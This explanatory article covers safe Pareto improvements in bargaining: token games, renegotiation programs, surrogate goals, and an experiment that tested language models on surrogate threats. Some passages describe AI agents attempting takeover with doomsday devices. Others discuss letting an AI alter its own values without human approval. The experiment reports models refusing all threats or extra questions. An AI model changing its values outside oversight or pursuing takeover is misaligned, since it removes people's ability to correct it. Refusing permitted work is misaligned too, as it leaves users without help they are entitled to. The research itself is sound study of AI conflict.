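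The safety requirement can still rule out deals that would be better for both players on average. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's games, the delegates might be equally likely to end up at (4, 0) or (0, 4), for an average of 2 each. Both players would do better on average with a certain (3, 3), which is available. But no SPI can replace (4, 0) with (3, 3), because the player who would have received 4 would get only 3. Principals who agreed about the odds could do better by making an ordinary deal for (3, 3).

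### Promises that others can check

To use the Demand Game agreement, a country must convince its rival that its delegate treats a harmless standoff like a war. This is hard to show about an AI system and harder to show about a person or a government. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies promises that observers can check by watching what happens. Courts or concern for reputation could then enforce these promises.

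Their main device is the token game, in which players make symbolic moves after committing to turn the result into real actions. The players write down their moves, reveal them at the same time and carry out the result. They play for their real payoffs, so nobody has to adopt artificial ones.

In one example, two countries dispute a newly navigable seaway. Once dominated options are removed, each country claims only the disputed part, either with its navy or by announcement. If both make announcements, each gets 2. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send navies, each gets −10. The token game turns each payoff v into 0.6v + 2, so 2 each becomes 3.2 each, 5 and 0 becomes 5 and 2, and −10 each becomes −4 each. The countries produce the new payoffs with lotteries over outcomes of the original game, including some they would never have reached by default. For instance,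 the payoffs 5 and 2 come from a lottery that gives the first country 8 with probability 2/3 and −1 otherwise. The improvement is therefore safe only on average, and an unlucky country can end up worse off than it would have been by default.

Agents can make a simpler promise to give up certain options, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld call disarmament. For example, Alice, a contract lawyer, would normally slip loopholes into a contract with Bob, so he insists on a simple contract that is worse for both of them. If she publicly promises to leave out the loopholes, he can accept a fuller contract, and every outcome of their negotiation is one point better for each of them. Finding a helpful disarmament is NP-complete, but a computer can quickly find a token game that uses lotteries, if one exists.

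Players can also promise to do what they would have done by default, if they can prove what that was. For example, a player might have already announced a plan to follow the advice in a forthcoming paper. In Chicken, the drivers could promise to Swerve if their defaults would have led to a crash, and to follow those defaults otherwise. This does not require assuming that agents play matching games the same way, because the defaults determine the result. But proving a default is difficult, and a player who expects this protection may choose a more aggressive default.

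### A milder crash

Token games can do more if the players can also pay each other. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, November 2026) adds an option, Concede, for the second driver in Chicken.

| | Second driver Dares | Second driver Swerves | Second driver Concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First driver Dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
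| **First driver Swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Swerve strictly dominates Concede, so the second driver never concedes by default. But conceding gives the two drivers a total of 8, more than the 6 available otherwise. They agree to play this token game instead:

| | Token Dare | Token Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Token Dare** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **Token Swerve** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Each original payoff v has become 0.5v + 2.5. If the first driver picks token Dare and the second picks token Swerve, the second concedes in the real game and the first pays 3, which turns (8, 0) into (5, 3). The two results in the table's bottom row work similarly, with payments of 5 and 4. If both drivers pick token Dare, they hold a lottery in which they really crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both Swerve. This gives each an average of −2.

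The strategic structure is the same as before. In the random equilibrium, each driver still Dares one time in six, but the expected payoff rises from 2.67 to about 3.83. A driver who was sure of getting 5 by Daring still expects 5, so even two drivers who both believe this can accept the agreement. They cannot soften the crash further while rescaling both drivers' payoffs alike, because the driver who would have received 5 must still get at least 5, and the two payoffs can never total more than 8.

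Ordinary symmetric Chicken has no such token game, even with payments. Every outcome except the crash gives the drivers a total of 6, the highest possible, so raising one driver's payoff would lower the other's. The payoffs 1, 3 and 5 therefore cannot change. A rescaling that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves them all unchanged, so the crash payoff must also stay at −9.

A small asymmetry is enough to change this. If the first driver gets 6 instead of 5 for Daring when the second driver Swerves, a token game with payments can raise the first driver's crash payoff from −9 to −6, but the second driver gains nothing.

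### Selling a bet on the crash

The drivers in ordinary Chicken can still create an SPI by involving an outsider. They first sell the outsider a security that pays 24 if both drivers choose token Dare, and split the price equally. They then play the token version, but always Swerve in reality and pay each other so that their payoffs match the token result. If both chose token Dare, paying 24 to the security's holder reduces their total payoff from 6 to −18, or −9 each, the same as in a crash.

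A buyer who expects the random equilibrium puts the chance of a token crash at 1/36, so the security is worth 24/36, or 2/3. At that price each driver gains 1/3 whatever happens, and their joint expected payoff rises from 16/3 to 6. The drivers don't need to agree on the odds. Any buyer who thinks a token crash is possible should pay something, because the security never costs its holder anything beyond the price. However, the buyer is making an ordinary bet and may lose.

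The drivers must not make other commitments before the sale, since they could raise the price by committing to Dare. The buyer must have no influence over how they play. The price must also stay hidden until afterwards, because knowing it could change what each driver expects of the other. Under these conditions, an SPI exists in almost every game in which the players' total payoff can vary.

The scheme also assumes that players can transfer any amount of value without loss. Two powerful AI agents could use it only if they could hand over as much value as they would have lost in a war, and an outsider could collect it.

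### How often the methods work

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested the other methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3×3 to 9×9, with every payoff drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The mean gain below is how much the best SPI raises the two players' combined payoff, averaged over all the games, including those with no SPI. It is calculated as if all outcomes that remain after removing dominated options were equally likely.

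| Method | Games with an SPI | Mean gain | Games where both can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegates with new payoffs | 6.4% | 0.042 | 6.4% |
| Agreement on a single result or lottery | 7.5% | 0.044 | 7.5% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 0.046 | 8.0% |
| Single result or lottery, with payments | 10.1% | 0.050 | 10.1% |
| Token game with money burning | 10.6% | 0.049 | 8.0% |
| Delegates with new payoffs and payments | 12.1% | 0.053 | 12.1% |
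| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 0.151 | 13.3% |

Money burning means promising to destroy some of one's own payoff. It can help because a token game must reproduce the rescaled payoffs exactly, and the available outcomes may give one player more than that. But if a two-player game has no token safe Pareto improvement (SPI) without money burning, then money burning can benefit only one of the players.

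Token games with payments do far better than the other approaches, but in 71% of the games where they work, only one player can gain. If players will join only for a share of the benefit, token games with payments do only slightly better than delegates with payments. Games with random payoffs are also weak evidence of how often real disputes would allow an SPI, since many disputes may resemble ordinary Chicken, where most outcomes already give the players the largest possible total payoff.

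### Choosing between improvements

A game may have several SPIs, and the players may prefer different ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. In the Demand Game, suppose the delegates had another pair of unarmed demands that let the first country annex the desert peacefully. The first country would want to replace war with that result, but the second would prefer the original agreement.

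Payments make this problem harder, because the players can divide the same gain in many ways. In the experiment, when both players could gain from giving their delegates new payoffs, they had the same favourite SPI 97% of the time without payments and 39% with them. For token games, payments reduced the rate from 61% to 37%. When the players' favourite token games differed and one player got its favourite, the other received on average 15% of its own largest possible gain, or 9% with payments. These figures assume that each player knows how much the other values each SPI. In practice, those values depend on private beliefs about how the original game would go, which players may again have reasons to misrepresent.

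Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player can accept whichever SPI the other side demands, as long as it cannot be safely improved further. In many disputes every such SPI removes the conflict, so even the more accommodating side benefits. Symmetric games may have a symmetric SPI that both sides find natural. But if the two sides insist on different SPIs, they may end up playing the original game and fighting a war that either SPI would have prevented.

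## Would self-interested agents adopt such agreements, and can they be built into AI systems?

An SPI leaves every agent at least as well off as the default would, but an agent might prefer a third option to either. Oesterheld raised this objection to his own work, and CLR calls it the justification gap. In the Demand Game, each country expects a payoff of 1 under the agreement if the delegates play at random. But if the first country could bind its delegate to demand the desert, and believed the rival's delegate would see this and yield, it would expect 2 and would rather bind its delegate than sign.

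Oesterheld and Conitzer's equilibrium result shows that neither country gains by leaving the agreement if it is sure the other has joined, but not that self-interested countries would join.

### Keeping the demand and softening the conflict

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, let each agent begin with whatever strategy it thinks best, including any third course. They then ask whether the agent would lose anything by adding an SPI to it. Their agents submit programs that can read each other's code, and the addition turns an agent's original program into a renegotiation program, which works as follows:

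1. It checks whether the other side has also submitted a renegotiation program. If not, it does what the original program would have done.
2. If so, it works out what the two original programs would do to each other.
3. If both sides could do better than that, it proposes a better outcome for both.
4. If the other side proposes the same outcome, both carry it out. Otherwise the original outcome stands.

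In an example from CLR, two agents, A and B, are negotiating over the values of a successor. A demands a 50% share for its own values. B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so without renegotiation the programs end in doomsday. With renegotiation programs, the agents make the same demands, but each proposes that if they clash, both should attempt a takeover without doomsday devices, so they still fight but do less damage.

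An agent has reason to add renegotiation because it does better if the other side proposes the same fallback, and otherwise does what it would have done anyway. It can lose only if others treat it worse for being willing to renegotiate.

The two sides must still propose the same fallback, which brings back the problem of choosing between SPIs. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program list a set of acceptable fallbacks, and a rule picks an efficient one from those on both lists. A program can also offer different lists to different opponents, so accepting a modest fallback from one opponent doesn't have to rule out a better deal with another.

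They prove that, under certain assumptions, no agent need do worse than it would in its least favourite efficient outcome. In a typical bargaining problem, that outcome is the one where it fully concedes. In the game of Chicken used earlier, a driver who concedes gets 1, so both drivers would get at least 1 where a crash would have given them −9 each.

The same game shows why the guarantee extends no further. Suppose Alice is set to Dare and Bob would have Swerved, giving her 5 and him 1. If Alice's program offered to replace any crash with 3 each, Bob would Dare to get the 3, and Alice would lose 2. If the replacement gives Bob only 1, he gains nothing by Daring, since he could get 1 by Swerving. Alice can therefore safely list as replacements all outcomes that give Bob 1 and her at least 1, and Bob can list all those that give Alice 1 and him at least 1. The only outcome on both lists gives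 each of them 1.

This floor can be very low. If the drivers have only the original outcomes to work with, they can average 1 each only through a lottery in which they still crash one time in six. When two agents divide a prize, an agent that concedes everything gets nothing, so the guarantee rules out a war that leaves both worse off than having nothing, but not one that only destroys the whole prize. The guarantee mainly protects against catastrophe. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) gives the example of mutually assured destruction, which the agents would avoid if both would rather give in to any demand than be annihilated.

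### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem shows that adding these fallbacks never makes an agent worse off, but not that it always makes the agent better off. It therefore assumes that an agent will add them as long as they don't make it worse off. It also assumes that the agents know each other's payoffs, although DiGiovanni and colleagues think they could extend the approach to private information.

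A more doubtful assumption is that each agent is certain its willingness to renegotiate won't lead others to bargain harder against it. The argument for this is that if Alice offers Bob a fallback only on condition that he doesn't bargain harder against agents like her, he would lose the fallback by doing so. But Lukas Finnveden, a researcher who discussed the result with DiGiovanni, noticed that the published program doesn't impose that condition. It offers the fallback to any opponent with the right type of program, so Bob has little to lose by bargaining harder. CLR's agenda describes adding the condition as an apparently straightforward fix that still needs to be checked formally.

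Even with this repair, Bob might bargain harder against everyone who uses SPIs. An agent that responds to the details of Alice's program is easier to exploit, so Bob may deliberately ignore them and look only at whether she uses SPIs. Macé and colleagues originally described the assumptions about beliefs as mild, but in a July 2026 revision of their summary they described them as arguably strong.

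The theorem also requires the agents to commit independently, with neither able to influence the other's choice. In a commitment race, this assumption holds when agents lock in conflicting demands before hearing from each other, but not when one agent announces its commitment early so that others will adapt. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument holds without this assumption, but he wants to check it more carefully.

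Finally, each agent must be able to verify what the other's program would have done against a different opponent. If Alice can't check this, she can't rule out that Bob raised his demand because she had offered a fallback. She might be able to check by reading Bob's program if it is short, but this would be much harder if Bob is a large AI system whose behaviour nobody can derive from its code.

### Cheaper conflict can encourage higher demands

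Renegotiation improves on any pair of original programs, but agents that expect to renegotiate may choose different programs to begin with. Economists call this moral hazard. For example, people may take more risks when they have insurance.

Chicken shows how serious this could be (the calculation is an illustration, not a published result). Suppose both drivers know that a fallback worth 1 each will replace any crash. Daring gives 5 and Swerving gives 3 if the other driver Swerves, and both options give 1 if the other driver Dares. Neither driver has a reason to Swerve, so both are certain to Dare and get 1 each. Without the fallback, they would have expected about 2.67 each in the random equilibrium, so adding it leaves them worse off even though it is better than a crash.

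An agent that foresees this will join an SPI only if joining doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. DiGiovanni describes two ways to make that condition precise. One is participation independence, which means that an agent makes the same demands it would have made if the other side had not taken part, so the other side can't weaken its position by joining. Renegotiation programs satisfy participation independence because they keep their original demand against every opponent.

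Foreknowledge independence is stricter than participation independence. It requires an agent to make the demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side would not take part. Suppose an agent demands 60% of a resource from everyone, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known that the other side would not take part. This agent satisfies participation independence but violates foreknowledge independence. If the other side demands 50% and does not use SPIs, the two fight a real war because their demands add up to 110%. They would have split the resource evenly if the agent had never counted on an SPI.

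Participation independence wouldn't stop the drivers above from both Daring, since a driver who is sure the other will take part can Dare against everyone. Foreknowledge independence would stop them if they would otherwise play the random equilibrium, because drivers who expected a real crash would Dare only one time in six. DiGiovanni says the exact argument for requiring foreknowledge independence is less clear, though some researchers consider it important. The drivers example seems a good reason to want it.

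Vojta Kovarik, who has written a critique of surrogate goals and SPIs, doubts that agents could make such a commitment. Suppose a caravan promises to treat bandits with toy guns exactly like bandits with real ones. It can keep this promise and still choose how often to resist both. If it expects to meet mostly toy guns, resisting will do it little harm, so it will resist more often. The bandits may also attack more often, because toy guns are cheaper. To avoid this, the caravan would have to resist as often as it would have in a world where toy guns were never an option. Kovarik doesn't see how it could commit to that, since such a world might have had a very different history. He grants that this might be more feasible for advanced AIs.

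Oesterheld has a related worry that people who expect an AI with a surrogate goal to manage their resources in 20 years may take more risks in the meantime, including in how they train their AI systems.

### Giving an AI a harmless goal to defend

Kovarik's caravan uses a form of surrogate goal, an added goal that an agent defends as firmly as its real one so that others will threaten that goal instead of the real one. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016. Tobias Baumann coined the term in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), which compares such a goal to a honeypot.

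*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an AI agent makes some of Bob's business decisions. Alice tells the agent that she will spend $100 on hostile advertisements about Bob unless he leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she wastes her money and Bob's business suffers.

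Bob can instead make his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money, and this threat is as likely to drive Bob out of the market as the threat to advertise. If the agent refuses, she loses $100 as before, but Bob is unharmed. Bob also doesn't need to estimate how likely Alice was to threaten him, as he would to pay her a fair price for leaving him alone.

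Alice also needs a reason to switch from threatening to run the advertisements to threatening to burn money. If both threats cost her the same and work equally well, she may still choose the advertisements. Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to the advertisement threat, but if Alice doesn't know about the surrogate goal or ignores it, his agent will then be more likely to resist a threat that can hurt him. He could instead make the agent slightly more willing to give in when she threatens to burn money, but this leaves him slightly worse off, so the arrangement is only approximately an SPI.

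Surrogate goals don't stop extortion from working. Bob may still have to leave the market, and as Baumann points out, a malicious agent may still grow more powerful from what it extorts. The goal must also be credible, since Alice won't burn money to influence an agent she suspects doesn't care. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* adds that Alice may have private information about how burdensome each threat is for her, which makes it hard for Bob to know which threats his agent should treat as equivalent.

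The order of decisions also matters. If Bob's agent adopts the surrogate goal first and then decides how to respond to threats, it has something to lose from being too stubborn. If Bob fixes its responses first, knowing that most threats will be harmless to him, he may make it refuse too often. Adopting the goal first therefore comes closer to foreknowledge independence. It might also make verification easier, because others would only have to check that the agent's goal had changed and that Bob had left the decisions to it. DiGiovanni lists this as an open question.

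### A first test on language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could be made to treat the two kinds of threat alike. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy an overpriced listing in its online directory. In one version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours, at a cost to itself. In another, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

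The researchers wanted a model to give in to threats to burn money exactly as often as it had originally given in to ordinary threats. They estimated these rates by sampling 20 responses per scenario. Some models at first refused every threat, which would have made the test trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers rewrote the basic instructions to correct both problems before testing any surrogate goal.

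They compared three main methods:

- **Prompting:** They explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** They trained GPT-3.5 further on examples that paired a threat to burn money with a response to the matching ordinary threat. They used 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing.
- **Three steps:** One prompt asked the model whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat. If it did, a second prompt asked for a translation into the ordinary threat. A third prompt, in a fresh context, asked for a response to the translation.

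In the last step of the three-step method, the model is given only an ordinary threat. If it has detected and translated the threat correctly, the fact that the real threat is harmless to its user can't influence its response.

Fine-tuning matched the models' normal responses best, with the three-step method close behind and the prompt much worse. With the three-step method, GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios gave usable results. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on its own responses worked better than fine-tuning it on those of the more capable GPT-4.

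A surrogate goal should affect only how the agent responds to threats. Bob, for example, doesn't want his agent to spend his money campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. The researchers therefore wrote 1,216 scenarios in which a model could prevent money from burning but nobody was making a threat. Some were deliberately confusing, such as a bush fire "threatening" a house full of cash. The models' chance of acting to save the money changed by about 1 to 5 percentage points under the three-step method, depending on the model, and by about 9 points under fine-tuning. With the prompt, it changed by a little over 5 points if the model reasoned before answering and by more than 10 if it didn't.

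The prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions. It did not have this effect on GPT-4. The other two methods had little or no effect on such tests.

These results show that developers can make a model respond to a harmless threat much as it would to a harmful one. But the models date from 2023 and 2024, and the threats were fixed in advance. Because no opposing agent chose whom or what to threaten, the experiment didn't test whether a real Alice would believe Bob's agent and switch to burning money. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas in practice Bob's agent might answer hostile advertisements with a campaign of its own. It is unclear what the matching response to burnt money would be. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future tests measure how much other agents can extract with each kind of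 threat.

### Keeping the option open

By the time AI agents need an SPI, earlier decisions may have made one impossible. CLR's April 2026 agenda calls this lock-out. An early AI might bind its successors to a crude commitment that allows no fallback. It might also leave an SPI technically possible but give other agents a reason to refuse it, for example by raising its demands because it expects conflict to do little harm.

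Developers could cause lock-out while trying to make AI safer. DiGiovanni imagines a company that forbids its AI from changing its own values without human approval. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult humans, and thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment. That depends on how well the company defines the exception, since a badly worded one could let the AI change its values in other ways.

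CLR plans to test current models for behaviour that could lead to lock-out. It will check whether they recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer ones, including when a user asks for an irreversible one. It will also check whether they misunderstand what an SPI is, reject one because of a clear mistake about other agents' incentives, or treat unsettled questions as settled. CLR intends to begin with simple conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents. It would then give safety teams at AI companies the results and a checklist of practices that risk lock-out.

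According to the agenda, this work could backfire, because a model that learns to be wary of commitments might delay making those that an SPI needs. DiGiovanni also expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts.

Kovarik asked for concrete scenarios in which SPIs should help, and DiGiovanni agreed that such scenarios are important. Another commenter asked why powerful AIs wouldn't work this out for themselves, and what tests on current models could reveal about powerful AIs. In an earlier discussion, a researcher who had spent a long time formalising SPIs expressed some sympathy for a similar view, that AIs will adopt SPIs or something better without special help if people solve the basic problems of decision theory and game theory for AI, and that adding SPIs by hand won't work otherwise.

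DiGiovanni replied to the commenter that AIs would probably use SPIs unless lock-out had already removed the option. He added that AI safety researchers often study current systems to prepare for more dangerous ones, and he saw no reason to think this method would work worse for this problem than for others. According to the agenda, it is unclear how well evidence from today's models will apply to later ones.
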